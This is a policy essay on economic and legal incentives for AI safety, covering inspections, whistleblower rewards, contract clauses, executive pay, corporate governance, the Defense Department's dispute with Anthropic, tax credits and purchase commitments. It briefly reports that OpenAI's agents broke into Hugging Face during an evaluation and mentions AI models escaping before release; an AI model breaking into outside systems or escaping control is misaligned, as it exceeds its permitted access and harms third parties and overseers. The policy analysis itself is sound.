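The dispute over subpoenas shows how hard it is to detect violations when the company holds all the evidence. SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections, so the state depends mainly on developers' own reports, employees and outsiders such as Hugging Face.

Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from workplace safety in California, where the state's safety agency inspects some firms in dangerous industries at random. Random selection makes the effect of inspections easier to measure. When inspectors visit after an accident, as they often do, injuries might fall anyway because the previous year was unusually bad. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen.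 Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The inspected firms showed no detectable loss of jobs or sales and were no more likely to close.

The study doesn't show whether the threat of fines, the inspectors' advice or simply the attention made the difference. Workplace inspectors can also look for known hazards, such as an unguarded saw, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI test can go wrong. Someone inspecting an AI developer could still check whether a test environment has internet access, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts and whether the developer did the testing it promised.

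There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect all of them every year. Finding violations would then depend on how much the inspectors understood and how much they could see. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants full-time, which gives them time to learn how a plant works and makes it harder for operators to prepare for a visit. But inspectors may become friendly with the people they watch, so they need to move to a new site every few years.

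### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Employees often already know about violations that an inspector would have to discover. If ten people know that the developer skipped the testing, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If inspections alone catch 25% of violations, these reports raise the chance of detection to 55% and reduce the fine needed from $120m to about $55m. If better protection or a reward doubled each person's chance of reporting, the fine could fall to about $41m.

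SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of these employees shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company. Other employees, such as an engineer who notices a skipped test, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The federal draft that DLA Piper describes would protect all employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal AI rules.

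SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers rewards, but other American laws do. The False Claims Act, for example, gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are especially relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Employees might need paying to come forward because doing so can harm their careers. In 82% of the study's cases where the employee's name was known, the employee reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

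If a whistleblower's reward is a share of the fine, a small fine means a small reward. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, which may not tempt an engineer who could lose a much larger salary and the chance of working at any other AI company. Thirty percent of a $120m fine would be $36m. But a large reward might lead an employee to wait for a small violation to grow, in the hope of a larger payment, instead of telling a manager. A legislature can discourage this by reducing rewards for employees who delay unreasonably and by letting those who report internally first keep their claim.

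### How a weak rule can lower safety

A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the company adapting an AI model can make the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation, even if everyone obeys the standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, 2025) show this in a theoretical model where a developer builds a general AI model and a deployer adapts it. The two companies first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then decides how safe and capable to make the AI model, and the deployer decides how much to improve it.

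A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Customers pay $1m for each point of safety, and the two companies split this equally. Adding *x* points costs either company $0.05m × *x*², so each extra point costs more than the last.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | $3.75m | $3.75m |
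| Deployer's product must reach 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | $4m | $0.8m |
| Developer's model must reach 6 and the product 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | $4.2m | $4.2m |

Without a rule, if the developer did nothing, the product would score only 5, because the deployer wouldn't find it worthwhile to add more. The developer would then earn only $2.5m, so it does its share of the safety work. With a minimum of 8, the deployer has to make up any shortfall. The developer can do nothing and still collect half of $8m, so safety falls from 10 to 8. The stricter rule in the last row binds both companies. Each earns more than it would without regulation, because each can count on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues likewise find that well-placed standards can benefit both sides.

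In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels for either developers or deployers raise investment rather than backfiring, though strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the access fee after the developer has done its safety work, so a developer that leaves the work to deployers can expect a lower fee. In the example, the deployer would still have to spend $3.2m to reach the minimum, so the two would negotiate over how to divide $4.8m instead of $8m. The developer would get $2.4m, less than it could earn by doing its share.

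Which model fits better depends on the contract. A deployer that agrees to a fixed share of revenue before seeing the finished AI model is exposed to the problem, while one that can renegotiate or switch to another developer is better protected. Regulators don't need to find out which case applies if they also set a standard for the developer.

Neither model fits the $10bn disaster, which customers don't pay to prevent. Since developers then do little voluntary safety work that a weak rule could displace, such a rule is more likely to be useless than harmful. The case for putting legal duties on the developer is stronger for such a disaster, because a deployer can't contain an AI model that escapes before it is sold.

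## Writing safety into contracts with buyers, managers and investors

Even without a new law, a large customer can make the developer in the running example do its testing. The developer's shortfall is $30m a year, so a customer that brings it more than that in profit can make testing worthwhile by refusing to buy without it. Boards can put similar conditions on managers' pay, and investors can agree in advance that directors may spend money on safety. But contracts mainly serve the people who sign them, and those people don't include the victims of the $10bn disaster.

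The strength of a customer's threat to leave depends on how much profit the developer would lose after reselling the computing capacity. If it could sell the same capacity to someone else for a profit of $20m, losing the customer that brings in $30m of profit would cost it only $10m, and it would still skip the testing. The threat therefore works best when the developer has spare capacity or the customer is hard to replace.

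### What a buyer can ask for

Five common clauses can reward a developer for being careful.

| Clause | What the developer agrees to | How it rewards safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The model meets a stated standard, or has passed named tests | The buyer can claim its losses if this is untrue | The buyer has to find out and prove it |
| Indemnity | The developer pays if an outsider sues the buyer over the model | The developer bears more of the harm | Often capped, and limited by what the developer can pay |
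| Audit right | The buyer or its expert may inspect records and tests | Skipped tests are easier to catch | Few buyers have the expertise |
| Incident notice | The developer reports failures within a set time | Near misses are harder to hide | The buyer may have to keep the report secret |
| Termination | The buyer may leave without penalty after a serious failure | Future business depends on safety | Leaving is expensive if the buyer's product relies on the model |

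An indemnity can encourage the buyer to be careful too. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers if copyright owners sued them over the output of its Copilot assistants, provided the customers had used the built-in filters.

For the extra testing, the most useful warranty is a promise that the developer has run a specific list of tests, because that is much easier to check than a promise that the model is safe. American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far above the buyer's likely loss, and a skipped test usually costs the buyer nothing, so the right to leave is a stronger threat than a large penalty. If audits catch a skipped test 25% of the time, the developer must stand to lose more than $120m in future profit, or just over four years of the $30m customer's business. A one-year contract would not be enough if the developer doesn't expect the customer to renew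 it.

Few private buyers would go to this trouble. Suppose a bank that uses the model would lose $100m in the disaster. The testing saves the bank an expected $0.5m a year, so paying the developer's $30m shortfall would only be worthwhile if 60 such banks shared it, and each would prefer the others to pay. The bank will bargain much harder over leaked data and lost service, which affect it directly.

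Buyers care more about third parties when third parties can sue them. An employer that could lose a discrimination case like Derek Mobley's has good reason to demand bias tests from the supplier of its hiring software. Liability for deployers can therefore lead developers to make safer products, provided the deployers have enough bargaining power to get the clauses they want.

### Boeing's promise to Southwest

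A contract can also give a supplier a financial reason to avoid a precaution. In 2011 Boeing agreed to give Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1m on each 737 MAX if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training before they could fly it. Southwest flew only 737s and wanted its pilots to switch to the new model cheaply, after a short course on a computer. Its first order was for 150 aircraft, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing about $150m on that order alone.

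Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Telling pilots and regulators more about it might have led to demands for more training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing made the lighter training a design objective, resisted any additional training and pressured airlines. In 2017, the Indonesian airline Lion Air considered simulator training for its pilots, but Boeing employees talked it out of the idea.

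MCAS then caused the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

Boeing had motives besides the rebate. Airbus was selling a competing aircraft, and other airlines also wanted cheap training, so Boeing might have made the same choices without the Southwest contract. Still, the clause meant that disclosing safety information could cost Boeing money, and the people who died were flying with airlines that were not party to the contract.

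An AI contract could have the same effect if it gave the buyer a refund whenever new safeguards delayed a release or made the model refuse more requests. The buyer may have an innocent reason for wanting such a clause, as Southwest did. A simple remedy is to exempt safety changes from any refund or penalty. Regulators and insurers should also ask to see a developer's largest contracts, because a clause like Boeing's could undo much of their work.

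### The government as a buyer

Governments have more reason than banks to consider third parties, since many of the victims would be their own citizens. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes that companies leading on safety get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, and access to government data for safety research. Arbel argues that rewards like these are easier to pass than new rules while American politicians worry about losing a race with China. The government would still need to identify the leaders, and would face all the problems of tests and verifiers in doing so.

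Actual purchasing rules have mostly had aims other than safety. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, published in March the first draft of a standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an early draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". A June draft pulled back from that, limited what a contractor would owe for the removal of its system, and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause.

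GSA issued its final clause around October 1 without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause includes some changes industry groups had requested and takes effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). By the June draft, it was mostly about protecting data in language models. That matters to the government as a customer, but it gives a developer little reason to prevent a disaster elsewhere.

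Guidance that the White House budget office issued in 2025 does more for outsiders. It tells agencies to test AI systems before using them for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to offer those people a way to appeal. An executive order from the same year requires agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. People disagree about what counts as neutral, so this requirement mostly gives influence to whoever is in office.

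### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its power as a buyer to demand that Anthropic remove limits on the use of its model, Claude. In July 2025 the department had given Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. The terms for Claude allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and couldn't see how the department was using Claude.

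The department then asked AI companies to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree, and it refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

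The department argues that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that a supplier with a veto is dangerous in a war. Emil Michael, a department official, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty.

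Anthropic replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also gave the court evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

Two courts have reached different conclusions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which makes little sense if the company is likely to commit sabotage.

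But Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion by two votes to one on September 25. The same court had written in April that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the exclusion, in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. It worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. It also found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk in the department's systems, whether the department or its contractors used it there (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

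On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the ban at other agencies and the order against contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

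The wider measures threatened Anthropic far more than losing the contract did. Anthropic estimated that they would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while the department's agreement was worth at most $200m over two years. In the running example, a customer that offers $30m a year in profit only if the developer drops the testing doubles the shortfall to $60m. The shortfall grows further if that customer can also scare off others. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the department's demands. Rivals may well decide that such limits cost too much.

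Anthropic's two limits would protect people outside the contract, which is rare. But the department has a fair point, because voters didn't choose those limits and a different company might choose worse ones. A law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would have more legitimacy than either side's contract terms. Until there is one, a sensible rule would let an agency reject a supplier over its terms but not interfere with the supplier's other customers. The contract should also specify, before any operation begins, who can grant an exception and how quickly.

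### Paying managers to prevent harm

A company's managers may care even less about a rare disaster than its shareholders do, because they will probably have left before it happens. Suppose the developer's chief executive receives 1% of yearly profit as a bonus and expects to stay for five years. Skipping the testing, which costs $40m a year, adds $400,000 to each year's bonus, or $2m in total, and raises the chance of a disaster during those five years by only about 2.4 percentage points.

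Companies can hold back some of a manager's pay for several years and cancel it if something goes wrong. A clawback clause also lets them recover money they have already paid. If the chief executive loses this pay only after a disaster, about $82m must be at stake to outweigh the $2m gain, which is more than most boards would hold back. Cancelling the pay when someone discovers that the developer skipped the testing works better. The chief executive gains $400,000 from each year of skipping, so with a 25% yearly chance of discovery, anything above $1.6m is enough.

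Clawbacks work only if the board is willing to use them. Wells Fargo's staff opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission while under pressure to meet sales targets. The bank cancelled or recovered more than $130m of pay from its former chief executive and the former head of its branch business. But the board started doing this only after regulators had fined the bank and senators had questioned the chief executive in public.

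American stock exchanges must require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses based on accounts that turn out to be wrong. The rule covers the previous three years and applies even if the executive was not at fault. It doesn't cover safety failures, so an AI developer's board would have to write its own clause. A good one would name the events that trigger it, such as a skipped test or a concealed incident, and let independent directors decide whether one has occurred.

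Safety bonuses are easier to introduce than clawbacks, but also easier to design badly. In April 2010, Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. The well leaked oil for nearly three months. The following year, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history" and paid its executives safety bonuses.

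The statement was accurate by the company's own measures. Transocean calculated the bonuses from the rate of incidents and their potential severity across its whole fleet, so one catastrophe did not outweigh improvements elsewhere. Minor injuries and well blowouts have different causes, so a low injury rate is weak evidence of a low blowout risk. On the day of the explosion, managers from Transocean and BP were visiting the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. After public criticism, Transocean's senior executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

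As with other rewards for measured results, the bonus depended only on what the formula counted. A board can reduce this problem by setting the safety bonus to zero after any catastrophe, regardless of the other figures.

Microsoft took a simpler approach after hackers broke into its systems. In 2024 it made cybersecurity part of its senior executives' performance reviews and pay, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his own cash bonus. Judging managers individually lets the board consider things no formula covers, but it also makes it easy for a friendly board to be generous.

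### What investors can agree to in advance

Directors of an ordinary American company can spend money on safety if they think it will benefit the company in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. It is harder to justify a precaution that clearly won't pay for itself, such as the testing in the running example, which leaves shareholders $30m a year worse off.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a legal duty to consider more than profit. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, the directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. They could justify approving the testing by pointing to the people it protects.

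They could also refuse it. The law requires directors to balance interests but doesn't set how much weight each one gets. Only shareholders, not victims, can sue to enforce the duty, and they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2m worth if that is less. So the legal form helps directors who already want to be careful, but does little to persuade those who don't.

Giving people other than ordinary shareholders the power to choose directors can be a stronger safeguard. In 2023 Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose special shares would eventually let its trustees elect a majority of the company's board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and could replace directors who kept putting profit ahead of its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But a large enough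 majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 made that exception more important, because it brought in investors who had no part in designing the trust. Anyone relying on such a trust should check how large the majority has to be, who holds those votes, and whether the trustees get information early enough to act on it.

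In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the directors. OpenAI also committed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that, on questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

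On paper, this is stronger than the ordinary duty to balance interests. Directors of the developer in the running example could not use the $30m cost to shareholders as a reason to reject the testing. But almost the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation's directors would largely be checking their own decisions. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A power to stop releases does little about dangerous tests, though one incident can't show that the structure made no difference.

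Formal control also has practical limits. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. A board can't easily use a power if using it would make the company collapse. Investors can similarly constrain a developer that needs their money to train its next model, even if they have no legal right to object.

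Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is some evidence that a developer with this structure will give up money for its stated purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits even though Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from the government's business, and it told the court that dropping them would undermine the reason for its founding. But its leaders might have done the same in an ordinary company. The refusal may also have cost investors less than it first seemed. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had since risen, although Lin attributed the rise to an earlier order that had suspended the government's measures.

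### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

These structures are based on the assumption that pursuing profit makes companies less careful. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found a case where it seems to have made them more careful. After some American states deregulated electricity, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, while others expected them to manage the plants better.

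Hausman compared changes in several measures of safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity. Because the comparison uses changes over time, lasting differences between the two groups can't explain the result.

A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses almost $1m in sales each day it is off. A regulated utility could often recover its costs through customers' bills, but an independent owner could not. Faults that threaten safety often force a shutdown, so independent owners had a stronger financial reason to prevent them.

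The finding doesn't show that profit protects the public from the worst accidents, because the country has only about 100 reactors, too few for any study to detect a change in the chance of a meltdown. Federal inspectors also watched the plants under both kinds of owner and could order a shutdown. The incentive may also weaken as plants age. Hausman (2014) noted on a London School of Economics blog that some plants could struggle to stay profitable in the long term. An owner that expects to close a plant soon has less future income to protect.

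For AI, the study suggests interrupting a developer's income after unsafe operation. Customers could suspend payment after a serious near miss, or a regulator could take the model off the market until the developer had fixed the problem. In the running example, suspensions would make the testing worthwhile if each cost the developer more than $300m in profit, the same threshold as for near-miss damages. Suspensions should be much shorter for developers that report the incident themselves.

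## Using subsidies, prizes and purchase commitments

A government can also close the developer's $30m shortfall by paying for the testing. Fines and damages usually cost the public less, and many people will object to paying a company not to endanger them. But payment has an advantage when the benefit is knowledge that other developers can use. Liability for its own accidents gives a developer no reason to discover how to prevent its rivals' accidents. A government can fund that research and require publication of the results.

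Government payments also help when nobody can find the culprit. If an anonymous criminal uses a downloaded model to attack hospitals, the government has no one to fine, but it can pay to make hospitals harder to attack. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) describes a British plan that includes £70m for a centre on software vulnerabilities. Legislators who won't vote for penalties may also be willing to vote for a tax break, which is a large part of Arbel's case for rewards.

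In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel see an advantage in tax incentives because they can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. But some models should be unprofitable, such as the one discussed under liability, which brings in $70m a year but costs society $90m in testing and harm. If the government pays $30m towards the testing, a developer with only $2bn to lose keeps $50m a year after its share of the testing and expected damages, so it has a strong incentive to continue.

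### What a tax credit would cost

Testing costs the developer $40m and saves it $10m in damages, so a tax credit has to cover at least 75% of the cost to change its decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, proposes a 25% credit, which would leave a shortfall of $20m.

The benefit might be smaller still. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the plan with a developer that spends $40m on safety research and can then exempt $10m of its profit from tax. At the federal rate of 21%, the exemption would save it $2.1m, whereas an ordinary 25% credit would save it $10m. The group wanted Congress to put the credit in the 2025 budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), but the bill passed without it.

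A 75% credit would be expensive because careful developers would claim it too. Suppose four of five developers have so much to lose that they would do the testing anyway. Each of the five claims $30m, so the government spends $150m, of which $120m pays for testing that would have happened without the credit. Most of that money is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders, not a loss to society, but raising taxes has its own costs. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 20 cents in lost work and investment, the credit costs society $30m a year, while the additional testing is worth only $10m after subtracting its own cost. The credit would do more harm than good even if only one claimant would have tested anyway, since paying two developers would cost society $12m.

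The proposal tries to avoid this waste by requiring a developer to spend more on safety research than it did the year before. If the credit covers all of that research, as in Haykel's example, a developer that raises its spending from $100m to $101m receives $25.25m for $1m of new work. If the credit covers only the increase, the waste mostly disappears. Either way, a developer that spends a steady $40m a year on testing gets nothing after the first year, and would do better spending $80m every other year. A fixed baseline, such as average spending in the three years before the law, would keep rewarding the extra work, although it would become less meaningful over time.

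A tax credit is also worthless to a company that owes no tax. Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could receive the credit in cash or sell it.

The United States already has a general research tax credit that covers some rented computing. *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, published by Bloomberg Tax, supports OpenAI's request to widen the credit. A wider credit would make both safety and capability research cheaper, so it would give developers no reason to shift money towards safety.

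### Promising to buy something that doesn't exist yet

A tax credit pays for effort, whether or not the effort leads anywhere. With an advance market commitment, a government or donor promises to buy a future product, or to top up its price, if the product passes a test. The promise fixes the price, the quantity and the test in advance. If nobody passes, the buyer pays nothing. A company will find the offer worthwhile if

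chance of passing × quantity × (promised price − cost per unit) > cost of development

Suppose a company could spend $40m developing a device that shows inspectors how a data centre is using its chips. The device would have a 50% chance of passing the required test, and each one would cost $1,000 to make. A buyer who promised to purchase 100,000 devices if they passed would have to offer more than $1,800 each for the company to expect a profit.

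A purchase commitment has to come before the company invests. Once a vaccine exists, for example, buyers can push its price down towards the cost of making it, because the company can't get its research money back. Companies that expect this will invest too little. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) add in *Advance Market Commitments* that a bonus on each dose isn't enough, because a company without competitors could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. The buyer should therefore tie the money to a promised production capacity.

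### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the commitment in 2009. Companies signed ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose, and the fund paid them another $3.50 for each of their early doses. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the expected need, could collect 15% of the fund, or $225m, in these extra payments.

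GSK and Pfizer signed up in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India qualified with a cheaper vaccine in 2019. By then more than 150 million children had received a pneumococcal vaccine through the programme, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the commitment, accept that nobody knows how much of this would have happened without it. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

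The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that other manufacturers were already developing theirs, so there was little research left to speed up. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money. They built only enough capacity for the doses they had promised, and shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine in 23 countries.

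Gavi's own evaluations support parts of both accounts. *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* found that coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine was three to four times that of two other vaccines at the same stage, but it also credited other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research. It concluded that the commitment had expanded supply, although demand might have been high without it.

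The price is also in dispute. MSF thinks donors overpaid because they knew too little about manufacturers' costs. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, but argue that offering too little and getting no vaccine is much worse than overpaying. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price.

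The commitment probably brought a nearly finished vaccine to poor countries sooner. But it provides little evidence that a promise of money can produce an invention, and much of AI safety needs inventions. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* describes Frontier, a $925m commitment to buy carbon removal. It may eventually provide better evidence, because affordable carbon removal didn't exist when Frontier began in 2022.

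### Vouchers for neglected diseases

In 2007 Congress created a non-cash reward for developing drugs and vaccines against neglected tropical diseases. A company that wins approval for one from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives a priority review voucher. It can sell the voucher or use it to have the FDA review another product in six months instead of ten. Vouchers have sold for between $67.5m and $338m, and recently for around $100m.

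In *Priority without progress*, Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026) examined all 14 vouchers awarded for these diseases up to 2024. About half went to products that countries with the disease were already using. For example, Latin American patients had taken benznidazole since the 1970s. Knight Therapeutics earned a voucher for miltefosine, which India had approved 12 years earlier, by collecting existing studies and submitting them to the FDA. An earlier owner had bought the drug for $8.5m. Knight sold the voucher for $125m, and shortages of the drug continued.

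Some vouchers may still have encouraged new research. Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development*, used 13,803 clinical trials to compare eligible diseases with common diseases of rich countries. They made the comparison in the American registry, where a trial had to be registered to count towards a voucher, and in other registries. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant. Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*, found more drugs in development for malaria and tuberculosis, but not for other eligible diseases. All seven developers interviewed for *Drug Development* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, said vouchers were a factor in their decisions, though they had an interest in keeping the programme. Rethink Priorities'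 *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* reviewed four studies and judged a large effect unlikely and a small one possible.

The programme mistakenly based eligibility on American approval, which an old drug can get, when Congress wanted new drugs. An AI reward could avoid this mistake by excluding any method that developers were using before the government announced the reward. The type of reward also matters. Arbel's list of benefits for safety leaders includes streamlined regulatory compliance, but it would be odd to reward developers for safety by checking them less.

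### How AI companies could collect for ordinary product work

Every AI subsidy, prize or purchase commitment needs a definition of what it pays for, and under any definition a company could claim money for work it wanted to do anyway.

| Scheme | What would count as delivery | Who would judge | How product work could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for safety research | Higher spending, published findings and a public safety framework | The Treasury and tax service, with advice from technical agencies | A company relabels work on reliability or ease of use |
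| Credit for buyers of safe models | The sale of a certified model | The certifier | A more capable model passes without extra safety work |
| Research grant | Reports on agreed milestones | The funder's experts | A company proposes research it had already planned |
| Prize | A solution that meets the published conditions | A panel or an automatic test | A company enters a method built for its product |
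| Bounty for faults | A serious fault that others can reproduce | Ideally someone other than the developer | A company claims for routine debugging |
| Purchase commitment | Working devices at the agreed price | An independent laboratory | The test rewards features that customers already pay for |

The main danger for the research credit is that companies could relabel capability work as safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight qualifying areas, including data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", which could cover much of chatbot design. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on capability than on safety. At a ratio of 100 to 1, a company could double its reported safety spending by relabelling 1% of its capability spending.

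Arbel replies that companies already have enough incentive to work on capability, so it would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially at the risk of a scandal. But relabelling doesn't require an elaborate scheme or divert any money. Knight collected its $125m by following the rules. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen do propose audits, but tax officials would need technical help to carry them out.

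If companies must publish their findings, they have less reason to claim the credit for research that mainly improves their products, because they would have to share the results with competitors. The rule won't exclude all such research, since companies already publish their work on human feedback. Congress could also limit the credit to subjects with little commercial value, such as the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. It should pay only for work already done, rather than promised. According to Arbel, OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but the team got only 1–2%.

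Arbel's credit for buyers might be 10% of what they spend on certified AI services. The credit would also reach foreign developers, as American tax breaks for efficient appliances led Korean manufacturers to redesign theirs. But the reward would depend on sales rather than risk. If the developer in the running example could raise its prices by the full value of the credit, it would need $300m of certified sales a year to cover its $30m shortfall. If it sold $3bn, taxpayers would pay $300m for $40m of testing. Certification would also have to measure something besides capability, and Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks don't.

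### Grants for alignment research

Grants suit early research because nobody has to specify the answer in advance. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an international fund that gave more than 60 projects grants of £50,000 to £1m in its first round, over £27m in total. Some researchers also get computing time, which universities often can't afford. The round cost slightly less than one year of testing in the running example.

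The Alignment Project fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. These reports show that the work was done, but not that it made any AI system safer. Both companies and universities can apply, but a grant to a university is less likely to fund research that would have happened anyway, since an AI developer can usually afford its own.

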